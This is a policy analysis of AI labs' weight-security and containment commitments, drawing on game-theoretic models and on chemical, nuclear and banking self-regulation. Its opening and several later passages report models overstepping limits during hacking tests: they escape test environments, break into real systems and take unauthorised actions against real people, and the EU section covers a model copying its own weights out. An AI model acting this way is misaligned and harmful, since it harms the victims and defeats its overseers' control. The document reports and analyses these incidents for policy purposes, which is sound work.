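The Seoul commitments may have encouraged the tests in which the models escaped. Companies had promised in Seoul to assess severe risks before and during training, and testing a model's hacking ability is one way to do that. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards on their public products because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. This is reasonable only if the test environment is secure, and the labs had made no joint promise to contain models during testing.

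The 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information comes closer to applying, but neither OpenAI nor Google clearly broke it, since a lab could keep that promise just by joining a forum. A critic could still cite it to argue that OpenAI should have shared its findings from May, or that Google should have announced its incidents sooner.

The Accord fills only part of the gap. Its promise of internal controls against unintended hacking would cover the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and an auditor might have found the weaknesses earlier. It is less clear how the Accord applies to contractors' machines. If a lab secures its own network well but gives its model to a tester with an open internet connection, the lab's auditor could inspect only the lab's network and miss the risk. Google could also have stayed silent for just as long under the Accord's published terms.

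### Labs that look harder find more

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that by September, Google was one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Anyone comparing the labs in August would have concluded that Google had the best record, although it had known about its incidents for weeks.

A lab can also have a clean record because it has reviewed few runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. If another lab had the same underlying rate but reviewed only 5,000 runs, it would have about an 81% chance of finding nothing, assuming each run were independent. It could truthfully report that it knew of no break-ins, although its models were no better contained than Anthropic's. Runs are not fully independent, because several can share the same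 faulty setup, but the example shows that finding nothing in a small review is weak evidence of good containment.

Anthropic's openness made it look worse than a lab that never carried out such a review. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Comparing labs by incident counts alone would penalize it for these disclosures. A fairer comparison would also include how many runs each lab had reviewed, who chose them, and how long the lab took to notify the victims.

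Labs also choose how to describe what they find. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google considered Gemini's behaviour appropriate. Both judgements may be right, but the public cannot see most of the records they depend on. Anthropic planned to give METR access to all the transcripts and to publish a lightly redacted one, which would at least let others examine its interpretation.

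The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was more forthcoming about a similar failure. In July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute published the number and nature of the actions, named the models and said when it detected the activity. It also notified those affected and committed to an independent review. The institute had less to lose commercially than a lab because it does not sell models, but it showed that a tester can disclose these facts without publishing instructions for another attack.

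## Why a lab gains little by promising more

A theft or break-in at one lab can hurt its competitors too. A thief who steals one company's best model can undercut every company that sells something similar, and a government alarmed by one lab's failure may restrict them all. The labs therefore share an interest in good security, which a firm joint promise could advance. Whether a lab gains by making such a promise depends on what security costs and what it expects the other labs to do.

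### Security that depends on other people

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this kind of problem using two airlines that must each decide whether to screen luggage. Screening keeps bombs out of the bags an airline checks in itself, but the airline has no time to inspect bags arriving from the other airline. In the paper's illustration, screening costs 185 per trip and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bag it checked in, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

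If the other airline screens, spending 185 removes an expected loss of 200, so screening is worth the money. If the other airline doesn't, the same 185 removes only 180, because a transferred bomb might have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. It is stable for both to screen or for neither to, since neither airline can do better by changing its decision alone (economists call this a Nash equilibrium). But each airline loses 185 when both screen and 280 when neither does.

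Labs depend less on each other's security than airlines do, because a thief inside one lab's network does not automatically get into another's. Shared contractors are an exception, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed. Otherwise, the labs are connected mainly by the consequences of a theft.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian distinguishes situations by whose effort counts. Sometimes only the weakest effort matters, as with a city wall that attackers will cross at its lowest point. If several labs have equally dangerous models, preventing theft works this way, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded model. No lab then has a reason to do more than the least willing one. Varian also found that such systems become less reliable as more parties with different costs join.

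In other situations only the best effort matters. For example, once one lab has discovered a new jailbreak and told the others, they can all defend against it. Varian's model predicts that here the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will do all the work, and the others will free-ride, benefiting from that work without contributing.

### A worked example with two labs

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A thief robs whichever of two labs is less secure. If neither is secure he picks one at random, and if both are secure he gives up. The victim loses 30 because a rival now has its model. Any theft also costs both labs 40, through lost customers and new restrictions. Securing the weights costs each lab an amount C. Lab A's losses are:

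| | Lab B secures | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures | C | C + 40 |
| Lab A does not | 70 | 55 |

The 55 is the 40 that any theft costs, plus a half chance of losing 30.

If B leaves its weights exposed, a theft will happen whatever A does. By securing its own weights, A gains only the certainty of not being the victim, which is worth 15, so it secures only if C is below 15. If B secures, a theft will happen only if A leaves its weights exposed. A would then lose 70, so it secures if C is below 70. Each lab loses C if both secure and 55 if neither does, so both prefer joint security only when C is below 55.

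| Cost of securing | What the labs do | What a promise would add |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Each secures, whatever the other does | Nothing, since they would do it anyway |
| 15 to 55 | Each secures only if it trusts the other to | It can move both to the outcome they prefer |
| 55 to 70 | Both securing is stable, but both would prefer that neither did | Neither lab has a reason to offer one |
| Above 70 | Neither secures | Neither lab would keep it |

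A promise to secure is useful when security costs between 15 and 55, provided the other lab believes the promise. Lab A does better by securing if it thinks the chance that B will secure is greater than (C − 15)/55, where C is the cost of security. A therefore needs to be about 27% confident at a cost of 30, and about 64% confident at a cost of 50. A pledge to keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment" might be enough for cheap measures, but it seems unlikely to persuade a competitor to pay for expensive ones.

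A lab could also lead by example. If A visibly secures its weights first at a cost of 30, B can either pay 30 as well or lose 70, so B follows. Varian also found that when parties act in turn and only the weakest effort counts, they reach the best of the stable outcomes without needing a promise. But this requires B to see what A has done, and labs cannot see each other's defences.

The example has so far left out harm to the public. Suppose a theft also does 100 of harm to outsiders, and securing costs each lab 60. If both labs secure, they lose 120 between them. If neither does, they lose 110 and outsiders lose 100. Securing gives the smaller total loss, but the labs together are 10 better off without it, so if they were free to make any agreement, they would agree not to secure. If securing cost more than 70, each lab would choose not to secure even without an agreement. So when security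 costs each lab more than 55, outsiders need someone other than the labs to insist on it.

A government could make a lab secure its weights, whatever the other lab does, by setting a fine greater than C − 15, where C is the cost of securing them. That threshold is 45 when C is 60 and 65 when C is 80. Liability is another option, but Varian shows that when only the weakest effort counts, making a party pay for any loss it causes is not generally enough. The court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall short of it. None of the labs' joint texts contains a standard precise enough for a court to use.

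Nobody has published figures that show where real labs fall on this scale. Basic defences against criminals probably cost a lab much less than a theft would, so it would adopt them without a joint promise. SL5, with its isolated networks and redesigned hardware, may well cost more than the labs think it is worth to them. If so, a joint promise would make the most difference for defences between these two levels.

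The labs have not asked to see each other's audit results, even when they agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord. They probably would have asked if they believed that only a lack of mutual trust kept them from promising more. Either they are mostly promising what they would have done anyway, or something else is stopping them.

### Proof of security can help a thief

One possible obstacle is that by showing others how it guards its weights, a lab may also show a thief where to attack. Kunreuther and Heal discuss a similar problem with burglars, in which a homeowner who puts up an alarm sign sends the burglar to a neighbour's house. By contrast, thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, so they have reason to be wary of every car. According to research Kunreuther and Heal cite, people who install LoJack receive less than a tenth of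 its total benefit to society.

The worked example assumed that the thief could tell which lab was less secure. Suppose instead that he can't, so he picks a lab at random and tries once. Securing its weights then spares a lab a 50% chance of losing 70, so it will secure them on its own at any cost up to 35, compared with 15 before. At costs between 35 and 55, both labs would still prefer that both secured their weights, but each can save money by leaving its own exposed and hoping that the thief picks the other lab. A promise without a penalty would fail in that range even if each lab fully trusted the other. Hiding which lab is less secure gives each lab more reason to protect itself, but also makes cheating on a joint promise more attractive.

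It also makes bluffing possible. Kunreuther and Heal tell of an economist who put a fake alarm panel with a red light outside his house. He later bought a real alarm but believed the panel still kept burglars away. A lab could likewise publish an account that overstates its defences, so a competitor who wants to be sure needs someone to inspect them.

Labs treat some information as dangerous to share. Anthropic, for example, withheld its model architecture from METR's staff. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to share some safety tools privately because they are too sensitive to release. But a thief would learn very little from a confidential audit with a published verdict.

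Secrecy is not the main obstacle to stronger joint commitments. Labs keep the details of their defences private, but they could still accept confidential inspections and publish harmless facts about those defences. Anthropic showed that confidential access is possible when it let METR in. Yet the labs have never jointly promised a confidential audit of weight security, and the Frontier Model Forum has not released even a count of the reports its members exchange. Secrecy explains why outsiders cannot read a lab's security plans, but not why they cannot learn whether anyone independent has checked them.

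### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a lab's lawyers have reason to worry when its engineers meet with a rival's. The best evidence that this concern has mattered is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which took about a year of legal and technical preparation. The forum says its legal infrastructure ensures that members comply with competition law when they exchange threat reports.

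The Justice Department gave the labs some reason to be cautious. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said his team wanted to make sure companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Asked about the labs' joint work against Chinese copying, he said only that the division monitored such things in AI.

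OpenAI has since played down the antitrust problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that when Lehane described the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, he added that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. This weakens the argument that competition law is why the labs' promises are thin, because OpenAI, which perhaps has the most to lose from a lawsuit, was willing to say publicly that it could go ahead without one.

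The Justice Department was also fairly encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who by then oversaw the antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Under the existing guidance, which dates from 2014, properly designed sharing of technical information about threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns, according to *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq.

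That analysis distinguishes between sharing information about threats or weaknesses, which resembles what the 2014 guidance allows, and agreeing on release dates or the pace of development, which comes much closer to limiting output. A joint promise to protect weights against criminal gangs seems closer to the first, because it would leave every lab free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. It would still carry some risk, because the analysis puts technical standards among the more sensitive subjects, and a costly standard could keep small competitors out.

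Much of the labs' lobbying has concerned the riskier kind of agreement. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal agency that enforces competition law. He had already said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

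A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect information sharing about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take the companies' technology. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The Banks–Schiff proposal would make it safer for a lab to warn its competitors, but as described it would not require a lab to warn them or to secure its own weights.

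Private lawsuits are a better reason for caution, because friendly officials cannot prevent them. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Agency guidance would not bind a court in such a case, though a judge might find it persuasive. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development rather than security, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude from it that executives should say as little as possible together in public.

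There are ways to reduce this antitrust risk. Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public.

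Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger antitrust protection to voluntary agreements that the president initiates for national defence. The Attorney General must find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would do, and the government must ordinarily publish it. President Trump has used the power for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. He does not appear to have used it for the security of AI models.

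Competition law probably slowed the sharing of information, but it is a poor explanation for weak promises about each lab's own defences. If it were the main obstacle, the labs would promise more separately than together, and more in texts that a government had arranged. The record partly supports the first prediction, since Anthropic's own roadmap is more specific than any joint text. But any lab could announce, without a competitor's permission, that it will reach SL4 by a given date and let an auditor confirm it, and none appears to have done so. The second prediction has less support. In 2023 Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease worries about competition law, but the weight-security promise in that deal was still vague, and the Accord left out weight theft.

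### Wide membership and vague wording

The easiest way to get more companies to sign a joint commitment is to ask less of them. The undemanding terms of the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's cyber defence letter attracted many companies, whereas Meta refused to sign the stricter EU code. Kunreuther and Heal similarly expected that if airlines felt they couldn't afford a security measure even when all of them adopted it, they would resist their trade association's attempts to require it and ask the government to pay.

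Wide membership does have value, because one holdout with an equally good model is enough to remove the benefit of trust between the others. If the worked example included a third lab that never secured its weights, a theft would happen whatever the other two did. Each of them would then secure its weights only if that cost less than 15, and there would be no range of costs in which trust could help. Labs therefore have good reason to ask what a joint promise achieves while DeepSeek stays out, or while other developers give similar models away.

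But a vague promise does not solve this problem, because the third lab can sign it and still leave its weights exposed. If it does, the thief will steal them, and the other labs will be no better protected.

Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, suggest instead finding the smallest group whose members, by securing themselves, would make it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. In a three-lab version of the example, with security costing each lab 30, two labs are enough. Once they have visibly secured themselves, the third can pay 30 or become the thief's only target and lose 70. The two could start with a strict agreement and let the third join later. Kunreuther and Heal note that a trade association can add pressure by having its members refuse business with outsiders that don't meet its rules. An airline, for example, can turn away unscreened bags. The Frontier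 Model Forum could similarly withhold threat reports from any company that failed an audit.

There is limited evidence that drafters traded precision for members, which would have left small groups with firmer promises than large ones. The Accord has six signatories and calls for external auditors, which the sixteen original Seoul signatories did not promise. But the first White House deal had only seven signatories, and its promise on weight security was as vague as the one eight companies accepted in September 2023. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large companies that already spend heavily on security, but sets no minimum standard for them.

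Shared interests may matter more than the number of members. A strict rule against theft would have suited some of the Accord's signatories much better than others, whereas all the forum's members want to stop outsiders from copying their models.

### The cost of security in a race

Strong security can also slow research. If a lab cuts the number of people who can access its model weights from hundreds to a few dozen, some engineers will have to wait for colleagues with access to run experiments for them. A lab that believes it is months ahead of or behind its competitors may care more about that delay than about the price of the equipment.

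A race changes the worked example because a delay hurts a lab most when the other lab doesn't share it. Suppose a lab that secures alone also loses 30 worth of its lead, which the other lab gains. If A and B both secure, each loses 45 by doing so. If A then drops its security, it loses 70 from the theft but gains 30 from getting ahead, for a net loss of 40. A is therefore better off dropping its security, and the same is true of B. If both drop it, each loses 55, although both would have preferred to stay secure and lose 45. Trust doesn't help, because a lab gains by cheating even if it is certain the other will keep its word. The labs would need a way to detect dropped security and a penalty of more than 5 for it.

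The labs' own words are the best evidence for this explanation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards partly conditional on what competitors do, and Anthropic cited the behaviour of less careful developers as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic's delay of its next training run also suggests that better weight security can set a lab back by up to two months, which could be a long time in this industry.

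Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much security slows AI research, which weakens this explanation. The companies that report a slowdown also benefit if others believe it is large. Anthropic's delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was due to security. Some measures, such as monitoring outgoing data, may slow researchers very little. Anthropic's delay also shows that a leading lab can accept a wait without a binding agreement.

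Labs in a race would make firm promises about measures that don't slow research and weaken their promises about measures that do. The labs' record roughly fits this pattern. For example, the insiders Anthropic excluded from its security standard are the people tighter security would slow down most. But the same pattern would appear if labs simply disliked spending money, because expensive promises are harder to keep than cheap ones.

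The race explanation also predicts that the labs would welcome a rule that slowed them all equally, and in the summer of 2026 they began to ask for one.

### What governments offered, and what the labs asked for

Both recent US administrations chose voluntary deals with the labs. Biden's officials presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards legislation, while Trump's have often treated voluntary action as the preferred policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). His administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). In December 2026 the Justice Department told companies that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

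A lab deciding whether to promise more considers what will happen if it refuses. If it expects a strict law, it may offer a firmer promise to avoid one, but it has no reason to if it expects only another vague promise. Members of Congress have drafted stricter rules, including a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But none of the main bipartisan proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*.

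The government has also made precise promises slightly riskier. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promises to keep its weights at SL3 and fails, it has made a specific public claim that proved false. A promise of "appropriate" security is easier to defend, because the company can argue that it kept it. The Justice Department's December memo may have a similar effect. It cites the Accord in explaining what controls companies should have, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). This could give the Accord some indirect force, but it also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they sign next.

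By July 2026 the heads of three leading labs had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a body that could set standards, certify companies and restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about who should run it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*:

- Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a model's release from the start.
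- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The industry would pay for it, and reviews would begin as voluntary but could become compulsory.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies would have to meet its standards to get access to frontier models and markets.

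The plans fit the idea that labs are stuck in a race and want someone to bind all of them at once. They also fit the less flattering explanation that large labs want rules that keep out competitors. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported critics' concern that the largest labs, which already have lawyers and security teams, could cope with certification much more easily than start-ups. Ferguson made a similar complaint about "moat digging". Labs could have both motives, because a rule that makes every lab safer may also make it harder to start a new one.

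The disagreement matters because a lab that expects to fall behind on security would much rather face Hassabis's voluntary reviews than Amodei's agency, which could stop a launch immediately. The reported plans also focus on what models can do when people use them, and Axios did not find agreement among the three men on protecting weights from theft. A regulator based on their common plan could approve a model as safe to release without checking who had been able to copy it.

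OpenAI, at least, did not insist on its own design. When asked in September about several bills before Congress, Lehane said the company would support "Whatever we can get through." But the labs could have hired a common auditor to test how well they guard their weights without waiting for Congress or agreeing on who should run a new agency. All three companies signed the Accord two weeks after Lehane spoke without arranging for an auditor.

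## Comparison with other industries and with binding rules

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and banks have also tried to protect themselves from each other's failures through voluntary schemes. Some are decades old, and researchers have measured the results of one in detail. Laws on AI security are much newer.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the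 programme to test whether self-regulation works when nobody punishes companies for falling short.

Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company should have, but not what the procedures had to achieve. For example, members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste without agreeing on an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes.

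King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They studied 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

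They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this result depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have truthfully reported great progress. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably contributed little to the fall. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's report of security improvements at its member companies doesn't show that the forum caused them, because the members might have improved just as fast without it.

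Later researchers tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined it. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. If local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, for instance, Dow's Louisiana plant is also more likely to become a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output, using the number of employees as a rough proxy for output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to similar non-members, which would cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress.

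The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Both estimates are favourable, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

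One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours, so companies will follow good advice about explosions without a threat of punishment. If this is right, voluntary cooperation among AI labs should work better for preventing the theft of model weights, which hurts the lab that loses them, than for containment, where a failure usually harms someone else. It should still fall short on theft, because a lab does not bear all the harm a thief can do with its model.

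### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. This audit requirement looks like the remedy that critics of the AI labs' promises usually ask for.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they give little support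 to the idea that audits made the programme work.

The auditors' criteria are the most likely explanation. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A badly polluting plant with well-kept records could pass. Another possible explanation in the draft is that by 2002 American law already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The auditors may therefore have been certifying things that companies had to do anyway.

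The White House Accord could have the same problem, depending on how its auditors assess whether a lab's controls are operating as intended. An auditor could measure a result by trying to steal a dummy weight file. Confirming only that the lab has a procedure for preventing theft would repeat the chemical industry's approach.

Responsible Care may still have benefited its members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. A scheme can therefore be worth joining for a company's reputation even if it does little for the public.

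### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led American utilities to create a much more intrusive scheme. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Senior utility executives sit on its board, so it is as much an industry body as the Frontier Model Forum.

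The main difference is that INPO inspects its members. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, about twenty people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their findings. They also watch the plant's operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

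INPO has no legal power over the utilities, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, pointed out. It relies on three kinds of pressure:

- **Other chief executives.** They see how each plant has done, and a poor performer is a danger to all of them. Slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS add that INPO can take a problem to a company's board, and that its pressure can lead to a shutdown.
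- **Insurance.** INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, and a plant's rating affects its premiums. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons it works, in slides published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.
- **The regulator.** INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it finds serious problems at a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

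If AI labs insured each other against theft and break-ins, a careless lab would cost the others money, so each would have a financial reason to insist on inspecting the rest.

INPO does not publish its evaluations. Its officials told GAO that publishing them would make plant staff less candid and lead companies to concentrate on meeting the minimum. But GAO found that NRC inspectors had to read every evaluation, although they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. An AI lab could similarly keep the details of its defences secret while letting a regulator see how an outside inspector had judged them.

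This arrangement has disadvantages for the public. About twelve times in two years, the NRC dropped a planned safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, and the public did not see those warnings. In 1982 the NRC also cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Governments that rely on the labs' voluntary schemes could also end up doing less checking of their own.

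GAO also described an NRC failure relevant to the design of audits. In the summer of 1984, an NRC team examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system, and the NRC's inspection programme had not detected the potential for them. The NRC then replaced its inspections of management controls with inspections of the equipment itself.

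It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees that judged INPO highly successful. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place called the industry's improvement over forty years "pretty remarkable" and gave the utilities most of the credit. But the utilities have all belonged to INPO continuously, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The evidence that INPO works is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

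### The banks' threat-sharing centre

American financial firms founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after the government asked critical industries to organise against cyberattacks. Members tell each other about the internet addresses, malicious software and methods that attackers are using. They can report anonymously, and they mark each report to show how widely recipients may pass it on.

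Banks share this information because the same criminals attack many of them. If a gang sends fake invoices to one bank's staff on Monday, another bank that hears about it that afternoon can block the messages on Tuesday. The first bank loses no customers by giving the warning, and it can expect similar warnings in return. The AI labs have also cooperated most readily against a shared threat, outsiders who copy their models.

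Anonymity helps companies share warnings that reveal their own failures, which are harder to share than other warnings. It would work less well among AI labs, because the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If one of them anonymously described a theft from a very large computing cluster, the other five could probably guess whose cluster it was.

Banks have also kept sharing information with each other while being required to report incidents. Since 2022 American banks have had to tell their federal regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Nuclear operators report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, and still share lessons privately through INPO. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a company should be able to warn its peers without triggering a legal duty. But the experience of these industries suggests that a separate reporting law need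 not stop companies from sharing.

FS-ISAC's success is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks its warnings prevented. FS-ISAC does not inspect its members or set a minimum standard for them, since bank regulators do that.

### Which of these features the AI bodies have

| Feature | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FS-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
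| Do members share lessons? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They agreed to meet and set best practices |
| Does anyone from outside the company inspect it? | Only if it volunteers | Yes | No | No | Yes, an auditor the company picks |
| Does the scheme judge results? | No | Yes | No | No | Only whether controls operate as intended |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Gentle pressure | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Nothing from the centre | Nothing public | Its own board should fix the problem |
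| Does a strong regulator cover the same subject? | Increasingly | Yes | Yes | Only recently, and mostly in Europe | The same |

INPO is the only scheme here that combines inspection with consequences and a strong regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on information sharing names nuclear energy as an industry to learn from, but the forum's members have adopted only that industry's practice of exchanging information between companies.

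The rest would be harder for the labs than it was for the utilities. Regulation had reduced competition between utilities, as King and Lenox note, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another's plant without learning much that her employer could use against it. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would be a serious commercial threat. The labs would probably need permanent inspectors who work for none of them, and those inspectors would lack some of the expertise and peer pressure that make INPO's visits useful.

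The labs could not easily do without the regulator either. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It cited, among other examples, a voluntary programme begun in 2004 in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

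### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. That wording is nearly as vague as the 2023 White House promise, but the code of practice that most of the leading labs have signed fills in much of the detail.

A signatory must set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then adopt protections that meet the goal throughout the model's life, until it deletes or publishes the weights. The code lists objectives for these protections, such as guarding against insiders and testing the defences. The duty does not apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, so companies do not have to guard capabilities that are already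 public.

The code also requires a signatory that discovers a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a copy of the weights leaving its control, to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days. This applies even if the model copies itself out, so the code covers part of containment as well as theft. None of the labs' joint promises contains a similar reporting requirement.

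The European Commission's AI Office supervises the rules. It can demand documents and evaluate models, with help from independent experts. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, so Meta can be fined even though it refused to sign. The main weakness is that each company still chooses its own security goal, within limits, and the AI Office has to judge whether that goal is adequate. Testing a model's abilities would not show officials whether somebody could steal its weights, so much depends on whether they also examine the company's defences.

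### State laws in the United States

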